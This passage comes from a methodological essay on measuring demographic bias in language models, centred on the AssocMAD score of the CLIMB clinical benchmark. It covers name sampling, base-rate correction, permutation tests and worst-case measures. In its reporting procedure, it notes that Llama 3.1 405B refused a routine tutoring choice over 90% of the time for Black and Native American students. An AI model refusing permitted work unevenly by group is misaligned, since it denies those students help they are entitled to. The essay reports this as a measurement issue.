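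Averaging over 94,739 diagnoses makes the result very precise for the 40 names used but does not remove its statistical bias. The same names appear after every diagnosis, so if the White male names happen to be popular, they are popular nearly every time.

Chance also affects the comparison between sex and ethnicity. Each sex has 20 names and each ethnic group has 10, so with c = 1 the expected scores are 0.13 for sex and 0.22 for ethnicity. Noise alone would therefore make the ethnicity score about 1.7 times the sex score. In CLIMB, only OpenBioLLM's ethnicity score is more than 1.7 times its sex score. In the other twelve models, the disparity by sex is larger relative to chance. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because all thirteen models were tested on the same names.

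### From one name per group to five

If individual names caused all the disparity, the score would be divided by the square root of the number of names per group. Five names would give 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 times the score from one name. A difference shared by all of a group's names would remain however many names the tester added. Zhang and colleagues computed the scores with one to five names, always starting with the most popular. The table shows averages over the five diagnosis levels.

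| Model | 1 name | 2 names | 3 names | 4 names | 5 names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 7B | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Square-root rule, starting at 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 7B | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.1 46.7B | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| LLaMA3 Instruct 8B | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
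| LLaMA2 Chat 7B | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA2 Chat 13B | 1.10 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Mistral v0.1 7B stays near the square-root rule, and Mistral v0.2 falls even faster. LLaMA2 13B hardly falls at all. A rough way to separate the two parts is to assume that their squares add up, as variances do. With $R_k$ for the score from k names, the part that would remain with unlimited names is then

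$$\sqrt{\frac{5R_5^2-R_1^2}{4}}$$

This gives about 0.15 for Mistral v0.1 7B, 0.28 for LLaMA3 8B and 0.93 for LLaMA2 13B. For Mistral v0.2, the value under the square root is negative, so these data show no evidence of a lasting difference between its groups.

These estimates are only rough, partly because the names enter in order of popularity rather than at random. The LLaMA2 models also change too abruptly for the assumption to hold. When each group gains its third name, the score of LLaMA2 7B jumps from 0.55 to 0.87. One extremely probable name could cause this. If only one group were above the mean, a score of 0.87 would mean that group had 56% of the total probability. Even a difference that lasts may reflect base rates, since a model may prefer one group's names in general.

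Zhang and colleagues state that their key observations stay the same however many names they use, and this is true of several of them. Meditron and Mistral v0.2 always have the two lowest scores, and OpenBioLLM always scores higher than its base model. The rank correlation between the scores with one name and with five is 0.88.

Some comparisons between models change with the number of names. The 46.7-billion-parameter Mistral model scores higher than LLaMA2 7B with one or two names, but lower with three or more. LLaMA2 13B, supposedly the most biased model, scores below LLaMA2 7B with three names (0.83 against 0.87). Asclepius looks less biased than LLaMA2 7B with five names, but more biased with one or two.

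Agreement between these lists is also a weak test because each list contains all the shorter ones. A stronger test would compare lists that share no names, such as the five most popular names in each group and the next five.

### Tokens, and what a name stands for

Names differ in popularity and also in how a model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, divides them. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined the tokenizers of 12 language models and nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register. Among 7,469 common names with a clear group association, 47.2% of White names and 17.6% of Black names were a single token in at least one tokenizer. The share ranged from 12.1% for Black women's names to 64.8% for White men's. After adjusting for how common and how long the names were, the odds of being a single token were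 still lower for Black names, at 0.42 times those for White names.

Nayeem and Rafiei then compared pairs of names from the same group that were similar in frequency and length, where one name was a single token and the other was two or three. In prompts about hiring, lending, fellowships and clinical assessment, the model's internal probabilities for words such as *worried* and *excellent* differed systematically between the two kinds of name. They do not claim that tokenisation alone causes the difference, since the names may also have appeared in different contexts in the training data.

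Other studies disagree about whether the number of tokens in a name matters. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) tested 686 names in multiple-choice questions about social situations. A name's demographic group and its number of tokens each affected which wrong answers BERT chose, even with the other held constant. Bhetwal and colleagues, however, found that the number of tokens made little difference to which name a model picked. Their models only had to choose between names already in the prompt, whereas AssocMAD uses the probability of generating the name itself, so its scores could still depend on the number of tokens.

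Splitting a name into tokens can distort comparisons when the first token is itself a name. If a tokenizer splits *Samantha* into *Sam* and *antha*, the probability of the male name *Sam* includes every case in which the model goes on to write the female name *Samantha*. Splitting does not by itself lower a name's joint probability, because a rare name would be improbable as a single token too.

Names may also be poor measures of group membership. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviews the problems of using names as stand-ins for groups. In one study it discusses, researchers compared name-based guesses of gender and race with how nearly 20,000 social science authors described themselves. Overall error rates ranged from 4.6% to 86%, depending on the tool. Tools misclassified 55–75% of people who identified as Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern and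 North African, but less than 10% of those who identified as White, Chinese or Korean.

Such errors matter less for AssocMAD because it does not guess anyone's identity. It only needs names that signal a group to the model, and Gautam and colleagues accept that names can indicate how others perceive a person better than how that person identifies. But popular names are not always distinctive. Secret NYC reports that Olivia was among the top two names for both White and Asian girls in New York's figures for 2015. DNAinfo (2015) lists Emma and Jayden as popular across ethnic groups.

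The distinctive names can signal something narrower than ethnicity. According to DNAinfo, the names popular only among White girls in New York included Leah, Rachel, Esther and Chaya, which often suggest a Jewish family. A score for "White" names from this list may therefore partly measure religion. All the names come from birth records, so a model may link them with young people, which could affect scores for a diagnosis such as dementia.

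An and Rudinger avoided some of this by keeping only names for which more than half of the people belonged to one group. But distinctive names tend to be less common and may represent fewer people. No choice of names can cover everyone, either. An and Rudinger found no names that met their criterion for American Indians or Alaska Natives, and two lists labelled male and female leave out non-binary people.

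### Dividing by a neutral prompt

The simplest correction for base rates is to compare each name's probability with its probability when the prompt contains no diagnosis. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, did this for BERT, which predicts hidden words. To measure how strongly BERT associates *he* with *programmer*, they hid the first word of "he is a programmer" and recorded the probability of *he*. They then hid both *he* and *programmer* and recorded the probability of *he* again. Their score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. Across five standard tests, WEAT found no significant associations in BERT, while this score found one in every test.

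A model that writes text from left to right has no hidden words to fill in. *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?* (2022) uses a neutral phrase instead. For CLIMB, the prompt could be "A medical condition is related to the name:". With q(w) for the probability of name w after this prompt, the adjusted score for a diagnosis is

$$r(w\mid d)=\frac{p(w\mid d)}{q(w)}$$

A tester would average these ratios over each group's names and then compute the relative MAD as before. Kurita and colleagues take the logarithm, but the tester should not, because it could make the scores negative.

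For example, with the base rates from the start of this section, a diagnosis might double the probability of every Black woman's name and leave the rest unchanged.

| | No association | Black women's names doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Group scores | 6, 4, 2, 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 6, 4, 2, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 |
| AssocMAD for the diagnosis | 0.333 | 0.327 |
| Adjusted group scores | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
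| Adjusted relative MAD | 0 | 0.19 |

The original score falls slightly when the association appears, because doubling the scores of a group below the mean brings that group closer to the others. The adjusted score rises from 0 to 0.19.

The neutral prompt determines what the correction removes. If a model links illness in general with Black names, a neutral prompt that mentions a medical condition will remove that link along with the base rates, while "This person has the name:" will preserve it. A tester could also use a name's average probability over all diagnoses, which requires no further runs but also removes any general link with illness. Reporting the scores before and after the correction would show how much comes from base rates. Very small q(w) values make the ratios unstable, so names that the model almost never writes are a poor choice.

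An adjusted score above zero can still reflect real differences in disease rates. *Hurtful Words* (2020), a study of bias in clinical language models, used the same kind of correction and compared the scores with published disease rates and with the share of male and female patients in hospital records.

### Shuffling the names between groups

Dividing by base rates doesn't remove sampling noise, because a diagnosis can still change the probabilities of individual names by different amounts. A permutation test like WEAT's, which shuffles names between groups, can show how high a score this noise produces. For example, if one group has two names with adjusted probabilities of 9 and 1, and the other has two names with 1 and 1, the group averages are 5 and 1 and the relative MAD is 2/3 ≈ 0.67. Every shuffle pairs the 9 with a 1 and gives the same score, so even this high score is no evidence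 of a difference between the groups.

For CLIMB, the test would work as follows:

1. Replace any name that appears on two groups' lists, so that there are 40 different names.
2. Compute the adjusted scores for all names and diagnoses, and the AssocMAD from them.
3. Shuffle the 40 names into eight new groups of five.
4. Recompute the AssocMAD with these groups, using the same grouping for every diagnosis.
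5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about 10,000 times.
6. Count how many shuffled scores are at least as high as the real one, add one to this count and to the number of shuffles, and divide. The result is the p-value.

The test needs no new model runs beyond the neutral prompt. Step 4 matters because a name that is unusually probable after one diagnosis is often unusually probable after others. A fresh shuffle for every diagnosis would average out these differences between names, so the shuffled scores would vary too little and ordinary noise could appear significant. To test sex alone, the tester would shuffle names between the sexes within each ethnic group.

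The adjustment comes before the shuffling because a significant result from shuffling the original probabilities could simply mean that one group's names have higher base rates.

Other studies have used similar tests. An and Rudinger reshuffled names between groups 10,000 times to check their results. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), which studied decisions by simulated people with different backgrounds, measured the gap between the highest and lowest group rates. It treated a gap as significant only if the gap was larger than 95% of those simulated with equal rates across groups.

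A tester should also report the excess over chance, meaning the real score minus the average shuffled score. The excess is easy to understand but tends to understate real differences. Noise and real differences combine roughly as squares, so a real disparity of 0.3 and noise of 0.4 give a score of about 0.5, an excess of only 0.1. A real disparity also raises the shuffled scores, because it makes the 40 names more varied. The corrected variance would be a useful second figure because variances add directly, which avoids the first problem.

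## One summary score or many pairwise tests

Shuffling names between groups can show that the eight groups differ by more than chance, but not which ones differ. A hospital that wants to know whether a model links asthma with Black women in particular has to compare individual groups. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (2021), distinguish pairwise measures, which compare two groups at a time; background measures, which compare each group with a common reference; and multi-group measures, which turn all the groups' scores into one number. AssocMAD is a multi-group measure.

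The choice depends mainly on what the tester wants to learn. To rank thirteen models by how unevenly they treat eight groups, a tester needs one number per model, and 364 pairwise differences would be little help. But a single number doesn't show which groups a model favours, or by how much.

### Correcting for 28 tests

Eight groups form 28 pairs, and each test at a threshold of p = 0.05 has a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the groups do not really differ and their scores contain normally distributed noise of equal variance, at least one pair will look significant about half the time.

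The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/28 ≈ 0.0018. This keeps the risk of any false alarm at 5% or below but makes real differences harder to detect.

A milder alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. In the usual procedure, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, the tester sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the last one that satisfies

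$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{k}{28}\times0.05$$

where k is its position in the list. That result and all those before it count as significant. The threshold is 0.0018 for the lowest p-value but 0.018 for the tenth. The mathematical guarantee assumes that the tests are independent or depend on each other in certain ways. Comparisons that share a group do not strictly meet this condition, so the 5% is approximate here.

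CLIMB's five names per group are too few for a permutation test between two groups to reach the Bonferroni threshold. Ten names can be split equally in 252 ways, so the lowest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252 = 0.0079, which occurs when every name in one group is more probable than every name in the other. Seven names per group would be enough. Controlling the false discovery rate instead can find significant differences with five names per group if several pairs of groups separate completely. For example, if all of one group's names are more probable than every name in the other groups, its seven comparisons each have p = 0.0079. The threshold for the seventh-smallest p-value is 0.0125, so all seven are significant.

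A better method reuses the AssocMAD test's shuffles of all 40 names. For each shuffle, the tester records the largest gap between any two groups. A gap in the unshuffled data is significant if it exceeds 95% of these recorded gaps. It needs no further correction because each recorded gap is already the largest among 28 pairs. However, one very unusual group also widens the shuffled gaps, which can hide smaller differences among the other groups.

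None of these methods makes it practical to test every pair for every diagnosis. That would take about 2.65 million tests, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.00000002. Pairwise tests are more useful for averages over many diagnoses or for a short list chosen in advance.

### Two patterns with the same score

A set with one outlying group can have the same MAD as a set with an even split. The two invented sets below both have a mean of 2 and a relative MAD of 0.5, but they have different pairwise differences and worst-case measures.

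| | One group at 6, seven at 1.43 | Four groups at 3, four at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Relative MAD | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pairs that differ | 7 of 28, by 4.57 each | 16 of 28, by 2 each |
| Largest deviation from the mean | 4 | 1 |
| Highest score divided by lowest | 4.2 | 3 |
| Lowest score compared with the mean | 29% below | 50% below |

The list of pairwise differences shows the pattern. In the first set, all seven gaps involve the same group, while in the second, the gaps are between two clusters of four groups.

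The first set looks worse by both the largest deviation and the ratio. But if low scores do the harm, the second set is worse, because four of its groups are at half the mean. A tester therefore has to decide which direction of deviation matters before choosing a worst-case measure. Both directions can matter for diagnoses, because a strong association might lead a model to suggest a disease too readily and a weak one might lead it to miss the disease.

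The ratio also depends heavily on the lowest score. If one of the four groups scoring 1 falls to 0.5, the ratio doubles from 3 to 6, while the relative MAD rises only from 0.50 to 0.55.

### What to compare each group with

Comparing every pair of groups avoids having to choose a standard group, but it takes the most tests. Comparing each group with the other seven combined takes eight, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0063. Five names per group are enough to reach that threshold, since there are 658,008 ways to choose five names out of 40. If all groups are equally noisy, the standard error is also about a quarter smaller than for a comparison of two groups.

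The average can be a misleading reference when one group stands out. In the earlier example, where a diagnosis doubled the probability of Black women's names, the adjusted scores had a mean of 1.125. Black women were 78% above it, and the other seven groups were 11% below it even though their probabilities had not changed.

A third option is to use a privileged group as the reference, as Young and Matthews did when they compared each group of patients with White men. This suits questions about discrimination and takes seven tests. But it does not test for differences among the other groups, and any error in the reference group's score affects every comparison. If the five White male names happen to be popular, all seven other groups will appear to have weaker associations.

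The reference group must also differ from the other groups only in demographics. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, gave six models 697 scenarios with two equally qualified candidates, one from a privileged group and one from a marginalised group. In the main runs, the privileged candidate always came first. When the models had to choose between two identical candidates, all six favoured whichever came first. After averaging over both orders, the models' remaining preference was for the marginalised candidate.

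Bhargava and colleagues rejected a score that measured only the severity of bias and not its direction, because it would rate favouring the privileged candidate and favouring the marginalised one as equally biased. AssocMAD has the same limitation.

### When equality is the wrong target

The reference can also be the real rate of a disease in each group. This works well with the scores adjusted for base rates. Suppose a model knew the true rates and treated CLIMB's prompt as a request for the name of a random patient. By Bayes' theorem, the adjusted score for name w and diagnosis d would be

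$$\frac{p(w\mid d)}{p(w)}=\frac{p(d\mid w)}{p(d)}$$

The right-hand side is the disease rate among people with that name, divided by the overall rate. The relative MAD of the adjusted scores would therefore equal that of the groups' disease rates, which is rarely zero.

Chen and colleagues list US rates for 15 diseases in their Cross-Care benchmark. Across the four ethnic groups that CLIMB uses, the relative MAD of these rates ranges from 0.08 for coronary artery disease to 0.51 for heart attacks and averages 0.21. An accurate model would therefore average 0.21 on these diseases, and a model with a perfect score of zero would be wrong about all of them.

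For example, diabetes rates per 10,000 people are 860 for White, 1,310 for Black, 1,320 for Hispanic and 1,140 for Asian Americans. The table compares three imaginary models, and its last column shows DivDist with these real rates as the reference. The third model swaps the White rate with the Hispanic rate and the Black rate with the Asian rate.

| Adjusted scores | Relative MAD | Distance from real rates |
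|---|---|---|
| Equal for all four groups | 0 | 0.14 |
| In proportion to the real rates | 0.14 | 0 |
| Real rates given to the wrong groups | 0.14 | 0.27 |

The relative MAD is the same for the second and third models, although one is accurate and the other is the least accurate of the three. Real models can make this kind of error. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 70B ranked Asian people first and Hispanic people last for all 15 diseases, but in the survey data, Asian people had the lowest rate of the five groups compared for 11 of the 15.

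Real rates are difficult to use for a whole benchmark because consistent figures exist for few diseases. Even the data for Chen and colleagues' 15 diseases have gaps. The table gives a rate of zero for chronic kidney disease among Indigenous Americans, which is almost certainly a missing value. The choice of groups also affects the relative MAD. Including Indigenous Americans, whose diabetes rate is 2,350, raises it from 0.14 to 0.27 for that disease.

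An accurate description can still be a poor basis for a decision, so Bhargava and colleagues asked models both who was likely to be selected and who should be. They took equal treatment as the target only for the second question, while acknowledging that some theories of justice would favour the marginalised candidate. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the candidates equally 55 percentage points more often when deciding than when predicting, while GPT-5.5 did so 14 points less often. CLIMB's prompt, "is related to the name:", involves neither a prediction nor a decision, so it is unclear whether equal treatment should be the target.

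### Pairing an average with a worst case

A common objection to averages is that they can hide the worst-treated group, and this problem grows with the number of groups. If one group's score is t above the others, which are all equal, the MAD is 0.22t with eight groups but only 0.02t with 100. Two studies of AI tutors address this by reporting both an average and a worst-case measure.

Weissburg, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Teachers*, told models one fact about a student, such as religion or income. The models then chose an explanation from several levels of difficulty or wrote their own. For each group s, the researchers computed the average difficulty $F_s$ and standardised it:

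$$Z_s=\frac{F_s-\bar F}{\sigma},\qquad \mathrm{MAB}=\operatorname{mean}_s\lvert Z_s\rvert,\qquad \mathrm{MDB}=\max_s Z_s-\min_s Z_s$$

Mean absolute bias (MAB) is the MAD of the standardised scores, and maximum difference bias (MDB) is the gap between the highest and lowest scores. For each attribute, Weissburg and colleagues also ran one Friedman test, which ranks the groups within each topic and checks whether their average ranks differ. The differences were significant for nearly every attribute and model. MAB was highest for income, and MDB was highest for income and disability.

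The standardisation is a problem, however. As printed, σ is the standard deviation of the group averages, so MAB would be 1 for any two groups that differ, however slightly, and could not show which attribute has the largest effect. It would make more sense to compute σ from the individual answers, and the researchers may have done so.

Neither measure shows the direction of a bias. For disabled students, GPT-4o chose harder news articles but wrote simpler explanations than it did for non-disabled students. Weissburg and colleagues count both as bias because explanations that are too hard or too easy can harm learning.

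In *Language, Caste, and Context*, Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026) applied the same pair of measures to students in India and the US. They gave four models 100 profiles per country, each combining attributes such as income, type of college, disability and caste or race. Income had the most consistent effect, with 34 significant pairwise comparisons after false discovery correction. For one set of exam questions, GPT-4o-mini wrote at a grade level of 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones.

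Their table of MAB and MDB has an error. It gives the two measures the same size in many rows, but MDB, the distance between the extremes, must be at least twice MAB, the average distance from the mean. The printed values seem to be the largest deviation of any one group. For example, GPT-4o-mini's explanations for American students had an average grade level of 11.33 for able-bodied students and 10.57 for disabled students on the same questions. MAB should therefore be 0.38 and MDB 0.76, but the table gives 0.38 for both.

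The table is still useful because it shows whether each group is above or below the average. On a set of maths problems, GPT-4o's explanations for disabled Indian students were 0.14 grade levels below the average, while explanations from GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, were 0.14 above it. The table also shows why a summary score should be compared with the value expected by chance. Qwen 2.5 32B's explanations for one caste deviated by 0.31 grade levels, yet Gupta and colleagues found that pairwise differences between castes were not significant after correction.

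### Worst-case measures for images and subgroups

Researchers who study image search often use MaxSkew. Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, applied it to 29 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They searched for descriptions that do not mention any group, such as "a smart person", and took the top 1,000 photographs of faces. With $f_a$ for group a's share of these results and $f'_a$ for its share of the whole collection,

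$$\mathrm{MaxSkew}=\max_a\ln\frac{f_a}{f'_a}$$

For the two invented sets of scores, with equal shares as the reference, MaxSkew is ln 3 ≈ 1.10 when one group stands out and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 for the even split. But MaxSkew only measures over-representation, so if one of eight groups disappeared from the results and the other seven shared its place equally, it would be 0.13.

Ramos and colleagues also used a summary measure to compare how well CLIP found the right captions for images of different groups. They converted the success rates to shares $p_a$ and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal shares, $\sum_a p_a\ln(p_a/q_a)$, where $q_a$ is one divided by the number of groups. This is the generalised entropy index with α = 1. It gives 0.20 for the singled-out group and 0.13 for the even split, so a summary score can distinguish the two patterns.

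They also found that results for a whole collection can hide bias in part of it. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on images with guitars. An average over all diagnoses could similarly hide a large disparity in a few of them.

Maximum subgroup discrepancy (MSD), which Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, introduced, searches for the worst case among broad groups as well as narrow ones:

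$$\mathrm{MSD}=\max_S\lvert\mu(S)-\nu(S)\rvert$$

Here μ(S) and ν(S) are the shares of subgroup S in the two distributions being compared. S can be any subgroup defined by one or more attributes, such as men, Black people or Black men. For CLIMB, μ could be the groups' shares of the total name probability, and ν could give each group an equal share. MSD can't exceed the total variation distance, which is half the relative MAD and therefore 0.25 for both invented sets. How close MSD comes to that limit depends on which groups have the high scores.

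| Groups with high scores | Total variation distance | MSD |
|---|---|---|
| Black women only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| All four groups of men | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Black and White people of both sexes | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Black and White men, Hispanic and Asian women | 0.25 | 0.06 |

MSD is high when a simple description covers the whole disparity, and the search for it also identifies the subgroup. In the last row, comparisons by sex or ethnicity alone show no disparity, so only the small deviations of individual groups remain.

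### Are extremes too noisy?

Defenders of averages can reply that extremes are less reliable and tend to grow with the number of groups. The growth is easy to demonstrate. Suppose the groups have no real differences and each score contains normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The expected results are:

| Number of groups | MAD | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 2.06 |
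| 8 | 0.75 | 2.85 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 5.02 |

This makes it hard to compare attributes in the study by Gupta and colleagues. Their American profiles included 50 students in each of two disability groups, but only 16 or 17 in each of six ethnic groups. If individual profiles vary equally for both attributes, chance alone would make the gap between the highest and lowest group averages nearly four times as large for ethnicity as for disability, and MAD about 2.2 times as large.

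Noise is a weaker objection to using the gap between the highest and lowest scores when there are only eight groups, because the gap is then barely noisier than the MAD. From one sample to another, the gap would vary by about 29% of its average and the MAD by 28%. With 100 groups, the figures are 12% and 8%. Skewed scores, which are likely with name probabilities, would make the gap even noisier relative to the MAD.

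Worst-case measures can even be less noisy than sums. Němeček and colleagues prove that with k yes-or-no attributes and at least N samples from each distribution, the true MSD exceeds the measured one by at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2k+\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ. The number of samples needed therefore grows in proportion to the number of attributes. For total variation distance, it can grow exponentially.

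With many attributes, total variation has a larger sampling error than MSD because it adds up the errors for every combination of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations. If all are equally common, a random sample of 1,000 people misses more than a third of them, and the measured distance from the true population is about 0.38 instead of zero. MSD's largest errors usually come from broad subgroups, which contain hundreds of people, so by a rough calculation its measured distance would be only about 0.04. This advantage matters little for CLIMB's eight groups, and the proof covers random samples of individuals, not a choice of names. But the comparison shows that a maximum is not always less reliable than an average.

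Individual examples can differ much more than group averages do. Gupta and colleagues show two explanations of the same physics problem by Qwen 2.5 32B, one at a grade level of 18.66 for a privileged student and one at 8.42 for a disadvantaged student. These differ by 10.24 grade levels, while no income group's average deviated by more than 0.68 for that model and set of questions. The two students also differed in several attributes besides income, and a pair of explanations chosen for contrast is weak evidence of the typical disparity.

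### A reporting procedure

A tester does not have to choose between the two approaches. The following order works for AssocMAD and similar scores:

1. Publish a table with each group's score, adjusted for base rates, and its signed deviation from the mean in percent. Where reliable disease rates exist, add the deviation from those. If the scores come from replies, include the number of valid replies per group. In Weissburg and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose an explanation more than 90% of the time for Black and Native American students, and less than 20% of the time for all others. Leaving out the refusals without comment would hide this.
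2. Report the relative MAD with the number of groups, its average over shuffled names and its p-value. The same shuffles provide a chance level for the gap between the highest and lowest groups.
3. Test the pairs that answer questions stated before seeing the scores, such as whether the model links asthma more strongly with Black women than with White women. Report the size of each difference, and use Bonferroni for a few planned tests or false discovery control for a broader search. With five names per group, a tester can ask up to six such questions, since 0.05/6 is 0.0083 and the lowest possible p-value is 0.0079.
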